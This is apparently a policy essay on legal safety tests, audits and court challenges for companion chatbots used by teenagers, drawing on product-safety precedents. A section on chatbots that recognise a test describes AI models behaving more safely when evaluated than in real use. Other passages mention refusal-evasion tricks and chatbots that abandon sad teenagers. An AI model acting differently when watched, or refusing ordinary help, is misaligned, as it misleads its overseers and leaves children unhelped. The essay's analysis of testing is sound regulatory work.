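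CPSC's 2023 proposal for table saws did not specify a technology. It set a test in which a probe representing a finger would move towards the blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut no more than 3.5 mm into it, too shallow to damage nerves or arteries. The agency expected this to prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion, although the cheapest saws would more than double in price to $400 or more.

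The test closely resembled the injury it was meant to prevent, and public comments had improved it. The toolmaker Bosch pointed out that an earlier draft would have let a tester bring the probe in at an angle and get a shallower cut, so CPSC specified a frontal approach.

An industry standard that specified a particular safeguard seems to have achieved less. Since 2010 it has required a new type of blade guard on saws, but CPSC found no decline in injuries up to 2021. A one-year study suggested a lower risk on saws with the new guards, but users have to remove the guards for certain cuts.

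Patents were the problem with CPSC's proposed table saw rule. In January 2017, a federal trade body barred Bosch from importing its own finger-detecting saw because the saw infringed two SawStop patents. CPSC named Felder's system as another alternative, but ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* reports that it is limited to industrial saws costing $15,000 or more. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) notes that SawStop sued Felder in May 2024. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the trade group Power Tool Institute, argues that some patents appear to cover any system that reacts fast enough to meet such a standard.

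CPSC had answered that a performance requirement would encourage new inventions, and it proposed giving companies three years to comply. That answer is weak if the patents cover the result as well as the method. CPSC also had no power to license patents or control prices.

Under new leadership, the agency decided to drop the proposal in August 2025 and formally withdrew it on 29 September, according to the Federal Register. It would have to publish a new proposal to revive the idea. Ferguson (2025), writing as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, supported the withdrawal and accused the patent holder of using rulemaking to eliminate competition. National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* called the technology proven and cited 4,000 amputations a year. The rule would probably have saved thousands of fingers, but it would also have given one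 company a great deal of market power.

### What separates the good tests from the bad ones

The four tests that took effect differ in who or what was tested, how directly the test measured the harm, whether anyone measured side effects, and how quickly regulators could correct a mistake.

| Test | Realistic subjects? | Close to the harm? | Side effects measured? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
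| Pill bottles | Real children, but no older adults until the late 1990s | Yes | Yes, through the adult panel | 15 years to change the adult panel |
| Lighters | Real children | Yes | Partly: the evaluations left out matches | Six years to add barbecue lighters |
| Sofas | No: separate pieces of foam and fabric | No | No | 38 years |
| Airbags | Only average-sized men | Yes, for those men | Not for children until the 2000 rule | Quick fix in 1997, full revision by the 2006 models |

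These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often legal tests go wrong. They do suggest that a test can have a serious flaw and still save lives, as the early packaging and airbag tests did. The sofa test met none of the four conditions. The table saw case adds a fifth condition, that more than one company must be able to sell a product that passes.

### Testing chatbots with simulated teenagers

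A chatbot test can't copy the packaging test directly, because nobody should expose a suicidal 14-year-old to an unsafe chatbot. As a compromise, similar to using an unfuelled lighter, teenagers who are well could help write the messages, with clinicians reading the chatbot's replies before the teenagers see them. Other teenagers could judge whether the simulated teenagers sound real, which none did for *SAFE-Teen*.

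The simulated teenagers should also be allowed to use the tricks that real teenagers share for getting round a chatbot's refusals, such as saying that a question about overdoses is for a short story. A test with only polite, direct questions would miss these.

Airbags show the danger of testing with one typical person. A chatbot might do well with an articulate 16-year-old and badly with a 13-year-old who writes in fragments or switches between English and Spanish. If it encouraged self-harm in 4 of 10,000 test conversations, it would pass under the sample clause on self-harm. But if all four were among the 500 conversations with Spanish-speaking teenagers, the failure rate for that group would be 8 in 1,000, twenty times the overall rate. A law could set a separate limit for each group, but testers would then need enough conversations from each group to measure its failure rate.

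TB 117 tested foam rather than sofas, and a regulator could make the same mistake by testing a language model rather than the app built on it. An operator could then pass with a careful model and later add a persona that acts like a jealous boyfriend. The test should use the version that a child would download, with its usual persona, memory, filters and notifications.

A chatbot's refusal to talk is the side effect most likely to go unmeasured, and the sample clause alone does nothing to prevent it. The examples below compare hypothetical chatbots under the clause's limit of 4 harmful conversations in 10,000, with and without a second requirement that at least 90% of sad teenagers get an adequate reply.

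| Hypothetical chatbot | Harmful conversations in 10,000 | Adequate replies to sad teenagers | Harm limit only | Both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends any sad conversation | 0 | 2% | Pass | Fail |
| Gives a crisis line, then changes the subject | 1 | 30% | Pass | Fail |
| Keeps talking and suggests a trusted adult | 3 | 94% | Pass | Pass |
| Agrees with whatever the teenager says | 60 | 40% | Fail | Fail |

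With only the harm limit, the chatbot that abandons sad children would score best of the four. If the state published the results, parents might choose that chatbot because of its score.

The second requirement would serve the same purpose as the adult panel in the packaging test, which stops manufacturers from passing with a bottle that nobody can open. It needs a separate set of test conversations, mostly with teenagers who are sad but not in danger, such as one whose best friend has stopped speaking to her. An adequate reply could be one that responds to what she said, leaves her free to continue and doesn't treat an ordinary bad day as an emergency. For a teenager who is in danger, the chatbot would have to offer a crisis line and stay in the conversation. The definition of an adequate reply should describe a minimum, because clinicians are more likely to agree on that.

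Nobody knows how much harm refusals do. A teenager whose chatbot won't discuss her problem may tell her mother, or she may find an app with no safeguards, much as an adult might replace a difficult lighter with matches. A regulator could ask a sample of teenagers what they did next. It could also ask hospitals to record when a young patient who has self-harmed mentions a chatbot. CPSC already collects injury reports from about 100 emergency departments, which is how Viscusi and Dalafave could study lighters. Such records wouldn't prove that a chatbot caused an injury, but they might reveal a pattern the test had missed.

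A legal test for chatbots could also favor one supplier, though less obviously than in the patent dispute over table saws. In the study by Peart and colleagues, only two models, both from Anthropic, would have met a legal requirement to suggest support in at least 90% of conversations with gradual signs of distress. Other companies can train their models to do the same, so this is a much weaker barrier than a patent. But if the requirement took effect next month, many small operators might have to rent models from a single supplier. A state should check that at least two independent suppliers can pass at a price small operators can afford, or phase the requirement in until they can.

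When a test causes harm, the agency needs to be able to act before it has a perfect replacement. The car safety agency allowed weaker airbags in 1997, three years before it finished its rule on testing with child dummies. If operators were cutting children off because of a chatbot test, a regulator could suspend the responsible part of the test within weeks and rewrite it later.

Parents may also relax once a chatbot has passed the test. Newspapers and shops described the new lighters as childproof, although up to 15% of the children in the test could light one. An operator would have good reason to advertise its chatbot as state-approved. The law could instead require the operator to publish the failure rate in plain words, next to a statement that the test covers self-harm but not loneliness or lost sleep.

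## What does checking cost, and who can be trusted to do it?

Verification cost is what regulators, auditors and companies spend to find out whether a company has met a rule. For a chatbot, it can range from under $200 to more than $1 million, depending on what the law requires. The results can also be unreliable, because a product may behave well only while someone is testing it, and an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to overlook problems.

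### The cost of each kind of check

Nobody has published cost estimates for every way of checking a chatbot, so this table combines official figures from California with illustrative ones.

| What the law requires | How someone checks it | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as a one-hour limit | Half a day with a test account | $170 per chatbot | Official wage estimate for a compliance officer |
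| A maximum rate of harmful replies | 10,000 simulated conversations, some of which clinicians read | $27,000 per test | Illustrative |
| A limit on harm to users | A year-long study of 13,400 teenagers | $1.3 million per study | Illustrative, at $100 per participant |
| A documented process | An independent audit | At least $38,000 per company, on average | Official estimate for draft cybersecurity rules |
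| Reasonable care | A 15-day trial | $158,000 in court staff, plus lawyers and experts | Official cost of a court day |

The cost of testing with simulated conversations depends mostly on how many of them people read. Suppose software flags 500 of the 10,000 conversations and two clinicians read each of those, while one clinician reads another 500 to look for failures the software missed. At ten minutes per reading and $100 an hour, the reading would cost $25,000, and generating the conversations might add $2,000. If two clinicians read all 10,000, the reading would cost about $333,000.

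The audit figure comes from California's privacy rules, which require some businesses to have their cybersecurity audited. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that economists working for the state estimated the draft audit rule would cost about $2 billion in its first year. That averages about $38,000 for each of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law. The rule covers only some of them, so the average per covered business would be higher.

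The cost of checking rises with the number of chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide. Inspecting the features of 100 apps would cost about $17,000 in wages, while running the conversation test on each every three months would cost nearly $11 million a year.

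California's enforcement budgets are much closer to the first figure. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $500,000 or less for AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. That would have paid for one lawyer, one secretary and $100,000 of expert advice, which is less than the price of four conversation tests. The Department of Finance estimated the initial need at $280,000, according to GovTech.

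The Department of Justice couldn't provide an estimate of the cost of enforcing AB 2023, a 2026 bill that ran parallel to Adam's Law. In *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations guessed that enforcement would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or nothing if the department chose not to enforce the law. The department expected that building real expertise through an in-house AI programme would cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the California Legislature's *SB 69*.

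These budgets may help explain why state laws require so many features that an inspector can see. States could still set measured limits and charge operators for the test, as they charge drivers for smog checks. They could also test the riskiest chatbots most often. Penalties under Adam's Law go to the prosecutors who win them. A single case over negligent violations affecting 1,000 children could bring in up to $5 million, though an agency can't count on that money when it plans its budget.

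Some requirements look cheap only because nobody checks compliance. An earlier version of California's SB 243 required operators to report data on suicidal conversations and undergo independent audits. The state's health department said its existing staff could collect and publish the data, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Later amendments removed the audits, as the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) records, so the state will publish the operators' numbers without requiring an independent check.

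### What startups say they would pay

The American Innovators Network complains that audits cost startups disproportionately, which is plausible because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A $38,000 audit would cost a company with $1 million in annual revenue almost 4% of that revenue, and a company with $500 million less than 0.01%.

The larger claims about compliance costs are weaker. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year. Neither figure concerns chatbot safety, and the article argues against state regulation of AI.

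Official estimates may instead be too low. The state's economists assumed that a company's first privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that a small firm might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the price to $17,760. He also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours. Those figures are guesses rather than records of what any company spent, and Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic". CMC (2024), in comments hosted by California's Chamber of Commerce, also argued that the official total was too low.

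Costs are also easier to estimate than benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment Preliminary Estimates* (2024) valued the first-year benefit of its audits and risk assessments at about $2 billion, but only by assuming that they would prevent 10% of certain cybercrimes. A similar calculation for chatbots would depend on how many children an audit protects, and there is no good basis for that number yet.

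Fortune's complaint about duplication deserves more attention than its cost totals. A company selling in several states may have to analyse the same product under rules that define the same words differently. If those states accepted one conversation test, a small operator could pay $27,000 once instead of several times.

### Volkswagen's cars on the road

American regulators used to test new diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car used its emission controls fully when these matched the official test, and cut them back on the road.

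Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars in ordinary traffic in 2013 with portable emissions equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, funded the work with less than $100,000. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

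The council had expected American diesels to be clean, and the researchers weren't looking for cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators kept testing. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. It had installed the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Volkswagen was able to cheat because regulators relied on a single test whose conditions the company knew in advance. Although the case is often cited as a failure of outcome requirements, a technique mandate would have done no better, since an inspector would have found working emission controls in the cars. The deception came to light because the law set a limit in grams per mile, which outsiders could measure elsewhere.

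### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on who should do the checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

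Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to some of the factories, without warning the auditors, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

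Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to hiring more honest people. Factories also responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

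The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Chatbot auditors in California may also behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because they would have reputations to protect and could be taken to court. But the old system's basic flaw was that an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client, and that risk doesn't depend on the country or the industry.

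Repeating a sample of an auditor's test conversations would work better for checking common chatbot failures than rare ones. If an auditor reported that a chatbot missed gradual signs of distress in 10% of conversations and the true rate was 30%, repeating 500 conversations would easily expose the error. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 500 repeats would probably find one or none, so it makes more sense to rerun the whole test for a few operators chosen at random.

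### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. It required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but largely left the method to the builder. Owners and builders could choose either the local council or a private certifier to approve their plans and work, and the two competed for their business.

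Thousands of houses then rotted. Many had plaster cladding with no gap behind it to let water drain, and some had untreated timber frames. The damage stayed hidden inside the walls for years. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the cost would reach NZ$11.3 billion.

Peter May, a political scientist, argues in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) that the regime gave builders flexibility without making anyone properly accountable for the results. The code stated a goal, but the people who approved a new type of wall often had little evidence of how it would perform. Certifiers also depended on builders for business.

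The performance-based code was not the only cause. Vancouver had a similar crisis at about the same time under a more prescriptive code, and allowing untreated timber was a separate mistake. May's explanation of why New Zealand took so long to notice is still persuasive. An outcome requirement protects people only if someone measures the outcome, and in New Zealand nobody routinely opened up walls to check that they were dry.

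Chatbot laws that require "reasonable measures" against harmful replies are more like New Zealand's code than like an emissions limit. They set a goal and leave the method open, but they don't specify who measures whether those replies have become rarer.

### The audits in Adam's Law

California's Adam's Law requires an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later, and another every two years. The operator must also commission an audit before a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator could therefore replace the underlying model several times between audits if its assessments found no increase in risk.

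The auditor must report whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe the operator's safeguards and include documentation of any tests of how well they work. The law doesn't require auditors to hold test conversations themselves, so an auditor could confirm that the operator tested its filter without finding out whether the filter catches most suicidal messages.

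California's cybersecurity rules seem to require more than written policies. Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) describes them as focused on whether security controls are in place and effective.

The text of Adam's Law that CalMatters publishes contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, which means the shorter version applies.

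The longer version bars operators from making an auditor's payment depend on the results, and it requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The shorter version omits both rules and relies on AB 1405 to regulate auditors. The official summary of Adam's Law still mentions the perjury requirement, which could mislead a reader who doesn't reach the end of the section.

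AB 1405, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has some good protections. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or have a financial interest that would be expected to impair their judgement. They must disclose what they couldn't examine, and anyone can report their misconduct to the state. But under the law, reasonable pay for an audit isn't in itself a conflict of interest. The law also bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the company only during the audit, whereas an earlier version made them wait 12 months afterwards.

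The timing also appears to leave a gap. California will start issuing registration numbers to auditors on 1 January 2029, but large operators must complete their first audits by that day. AB 1405's detailed independence rules apply to registered auditors, so an auditor who does the work in 2028 may have to meet only the general requirement in Adam's Law to be "independent". The state could close this gap by opening the registry early and amending the start date.

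| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | Adam's Law with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The operator |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The operator |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody |
| What the auditor reports | Pollution readings | Pollution readings | Policies, practices and existing tests |

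California lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the system that failed in Gujarat did. Its audits may also be harder to verify. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company has good internal controls. A number from a standard test makes a dishonest or careless auditor much easier to catch, which is an underrated advantage of measured limits.

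Much of the audit will also stay private. The operator writes a summary for the attorney general, and a company officer attests that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator then posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", with trade secrets removed, and must keep it confidential.

Legislators had considered a more open system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an April version with annual audits, a public yearly report by the attorney general and access to anonymised audit data for researchers. None of these survived, and neither did a provision in AB 2023 that would have let the attorney general share audit reports with child safety groups. CalChamber (2026) welcomed the removal of that provision. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets,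 but publishing a chatbot's failure rate on a standard test wouldn't reveal how it works.

Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year need no audit until 2032. This probably exempts most specialised companion apps, including some that eSafety in Australia found had no staff dedicated to safety. For comparison, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) phases in cybersecurity audits, which are due by April 2028 for businesses that make over $100 million and by April 2030 for those that make less than $50 million.

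A company with $400 million in revenue may have to pay for an audit of its passwords and servers four years before anyone audits its chatbot's safety for children. A lower threshold, or a cheap standard test for small operators, would fit the risk better.

TechNet opposed compulsory audits altogether, telling the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that they don't necessarily produce better safety outcomes than a company's own evaluations. The Gujarat results suggest this is true when companies choose and pay their auditors, but that is a reason to change how companies hire auditors rather than to abandon audits.

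California could do that without a new agency. Operators could pay into a fund, and the state could assign each operator an auditor at random from the AB 1405 registry. The law lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence and competence rules by following their own professional standards. Accountants can check records well, but the audits would also need clinicians to judge replies to users such as a suicidal 14-year-old.

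### Chatbots that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a test. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because its training includes many artificial conversations and text about AI safety tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Simulated teenagers may be recognisably different from real ones. Their messages may be too tidy, every conversation may lead to a crisis, and they may never change the subject to complain about a maths teacher. If a model responds more cautiously to conversations with these features, its failure rate will be lower in the test than with real children.

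Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of evaluation awareness, such as a remark that the situation looks like a test. They report the results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw so many of these remarks that it didn't think its early tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

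A remark about being tested doesn't prove that the model behaves differently as a result. Anthropic examined this in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. These experiments concerned AI systems in general rather than companions, and nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with simulated children.

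Even a modest effect could let a chatbot meet a legal limit in testing and exceed it in use. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of test conversations as tests. It encourages self-harm in 1 in 10,000 of the conversations it recognises, and 1 in 500 of those it treats as real. A test of 10,000 conversations would find about three failures on average, so the chatbot would usually stay within the sample clause's limit of four. If it treated all its conversations with children as real, its failure rate with them would be 20 in 10,000, about seven times the rate in the test.

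The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego, asked California to require that companies' assessments include "the risk of AI knowing it is being assessed and then cheating", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). Adam's Law doesn't mention this risk. A state could at least require operators to report how often a model's written reasoning refers to being tested. But an operator might then train the model not to write such remarks, which would hide the problem without solving it.

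### Tests without warning and data from real use

An unannounced test is the closest equivalent to driving a Volkswagen on the road. A regulator could open accounts through ordinary phones set up for a 14-year-old, chat about homework and football for three weeks, and only then mention a problem. The operator wouldn't know which accounts to treat carefully, and the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested. The test would intrude very little on privacy because it wouldn't involve any real child's conversations.

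Such tests take longer and cover fewer conversations, so they are better at finding common failures than rare ones. They may also break an operator's terms of service, which often forbid false accounts. A law would need to protect testers from lawsuits and bans. The attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots by 2028, and testers could use those complaints to decide which apps to test first.

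Data from real use would be more informative still, because it doesn't depend on how realistic a simulated teenager is. But it includes children's private conversations, which may contain things they haven't told anyone else. Removing names isn't enough to hide a child's identity when a message describes a particular school, illness or family quarrel. Some children might also stop asking for help if they knew a stranger could read their messages.

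A state could reduce the intrusion by having each operator run the same grading software on its own servers and report only totals, such as the number of harmful replies per 100,000 conversations with users under 18. Clinicians bound by confidentiality could review a small random sample of conversations to confirm that the software and the operator were counting correctly. If the failure rate in real use was much higher than in the official test, the regulator would know the test had stopped working.

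Adam's Law already makes operators keep some of the most sensitive records. If an operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat of suicide, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must preserve the relevant chats for at least three years. These records will help investigators understand individual cases, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the conversations that went well.

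The law's privacy rules may also hinder research. An operator can share a child's personal information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service, protecting users' safety or complying with the law. A study of harmful replies might count as protecting safety, but a cautious company could still refuse to take part. A short exception for approved research, with secure storage and a ban on identifying anyone, would remove that reason to refuse.

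In their December 2025 letter, the 42 state attorneys general asked chatbot companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish the results without the companies' approval. This matters because the researchers who exposed Volkswagen didn't work for the company, an auditor it had hired or the government. Giving researchers anonymised audit data, as the April version of Adam's Law would have done, would be a smaller step and pose almost no risk to children's privacy. The legislature said it kept audit reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information.

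## Which kinds of rule can survive in court?

Courts could block some chatbot rules before anyone learns whether the rules work. No US court seems to have decided whether a companion chatbot statute is constitutional, so the best guides are cases about social media and other kinds of AI. Most of these are rulings on preliminary injunctions, in which a judge decides whether to suspend a law while the case continues, based partly on which side the judge expects to win.

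Challengers usually rely on the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech or force people to speak. If a law targets speech because of its topic or message, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, known as strict scrutiny. Laws that apply regardless of topic or message face an easier test. Due process requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.

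| Kind of rule | Main objection | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | It forces a company to carry the state's message | The notice states a plain fact |
| Ban on a kind of reply | It restricts speech by content, often in vague words | A chatbot's output may not be speech, and children need protection |
| Time limit | It restricts access to lawful speech | It applies whatever the chatbot writes |
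| Age check | It burdens adults as well as children | An operator can avoid it by protecting everyone |
| Risk assessment | It makes a company give opinions about harmful content | It reports how a product behaves |
| Measured limit on bad replies | It still restricts speech by content | An operator can find out in advance whether it complies |
| General duty of care | It doesn't tell companies what to do | Courts have applied reasonableness for centuries |

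### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI's developer argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss them on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify as speech. But she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she or an appeals court could decide whether the output is speech.

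Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that current free speech doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms. Mei regrets this and wants courts to rethink the doctrine. Those challenging a chatbot law can add that people at the company chose the chatbot's training and persona, and that a teenager has a right to read what it writes.

Defenders of the laws reply that nobody at the company decided to say any particular sentence. They can also cite two rulings on a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. In August 2026 a judge refused to block it, describing such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the court later refused again. A chatbot is only partly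 comparable to a feed, because it produces its own sentences instead of arranging other people's posts.

In September Elon Musk's company xAI failed to persuade a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on tools that digitally undress people. The judge found that the balance of interests favoured the state "without hesitation", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), which criticises the decision, attributes it largely to xAI waiting almost three months to sue. A decision made for that reason would give chatbot operators little guidance on their own rights.

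Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, some bans on what it can say are much more likely to survive in court than others. States can keep minors from getting sexual material that is obscene for minors, so a ban on explicit role-play with children has a good chance of being upheld.

A ban on encouraging suicide may not survive in court. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide, though it allowed the state to punish assisting it. But that case involved adults, and a state has a stronger interest in protecting children. Explaining a method to a suicidal child also looks more like assistance than like expressing an opinion.

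Bans on chatbot friendship and flattery are the most vulnerable in court. When the US Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, it objected that the state's studies showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused harm. Most research on flattering chatbots involves adults, so a state defending such a ban for children would face a similar objection.

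### Notices and warnings

A state can more easily make a company disclose a fact about its product than make it repeat the government's opinion. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, relies on this distinction in challenging laws that require mental health warnings on social media. It sued New York over such a law on 13 November. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) writes for the group that the state would turn websites into its mouthpieces. NetChoice has brought similar cases in California and Minnesota, and a court has blocked Colorado's version, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

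A notice that the user is talking to an AI should be easier to defend, because nobody disputes that fact. New York's required statement that a companion can't feel human emotion is slightly riskier, since an operator that considers the question open could object to making that statement.

In June, Loesel noted in *The Bottom-Up Case for Regulating AI Chatbots* (2026) that nobody had challenged California's and New York's rules on AI notices, crisis referrals and breaks. Companies may think these rules are constitutional, or they may find it cheaper to comply than to sue. The techniques that have met the least legal trouble so far include crisis referrals, which have the most evidence behind them, and notices, which have little.

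### Time limits, memory and age checks

Virginia's social media law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16. A federal judge blocked it on 27 February because NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

This ruling is the closest to California's limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, and it suggests a court could strike them down. California could argue that a chatbot isn't a forum where teenagers speak to each other, and that its limits are looser than the one in that case. An operator could answer that the limits also cut off a 16-year-old who is using a general assistant to read about an election.

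Rules limiting a chatbot's memory may do better in court. In the litigation over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online, a district court thought NetChoice was unlikely to win its First Amendment challenge to the limits on using children's data. Those limits failed instead because they were vague. A rule that turns memory off by default, or stops a chatbot from using health information after twelve hours, is much more precise. An operator could still object that limiting memory restricts what its chatbot can say.

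Age checks have done better in court since 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify ages. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit also lifted the injunction against the Design Code's age-estimation rule. The court noted in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) that businesses can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children, and that the rule itself does not block content.

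Adam's Law offers operators a similar choice. But its protections for children include limits on time and on replies, so an operator that avoids the age check has to restrict adults' conversations too. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning therefore doesn't directly apply to this law.

Laws that use age checks to keep minors out are harder to defend in court. Loesel expects courts to reject the GUARD Act because adults would have to give up personal information to use ChatGPT, and minors would lose access to much lawful speech. Courts disagree about comparable social media laws. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled in favor of Ohio's law restricting minors, a decision that Techdirt's *netchoice* attributes to moral panic. The same month, a judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age verification and parental consent but let the state require a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks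 Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

### Risk assessments after the Design Code ruling

The Design Code also required businesses to report on whether their services risked "material detriment" to children, covering topics such as algorithms, autoplay and harmful content. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement blocked, reasoning that it made companies give opinions about content, or about proxies for content, and that this problem arose for every business the law covered. The court also blocked a duty to reduce the risk that children would see harmful material.

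The March 2026 ruling left the reports requirement blocked but revived much of the rest of the law. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. This required documenting how the law affected ride-hailing and ticketing services as well as social media, which NetChoice had not done. The ruling took formal effect on 3 April, and many provisions of the Design Code are now in force, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

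The risk assessments in Adam's Law resemble the blocked reports. An operator must assess whether its chatbot could cause severe psychological harm, which often means judging what the chatbot writes, and then reduce the risks it finds. The operator could argue that California is again forcing a company to criticise and then censor its own speech. The state could answer that the law covers narrower harms than "material detriment" and that a chatbot is a product, so the assessment resembles a safety report on a car.

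A law that requires companies to report a measured failure rate might be easier to defend than one that requires them to describe risks. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It paused the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If courts make the same distinction for chatbots, a state could require an operator to publish how often its chatbot fails a standard test, but might not be able to require the operator to predict the chatbot's effects on children's mental health.

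Another case may clarify this soon. A district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on, and xAI's appeal was pending in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### Vague words and fixed numbers

The Ninth Circuit found the Design Code's limits on data use and dark patterns too vague because they depended on phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". California gave examples of clear violations, such as using a child's data to recommend tobacco. The judges were more concerned about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, which might or might not count as harm under the law. They also worried that a company with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction.

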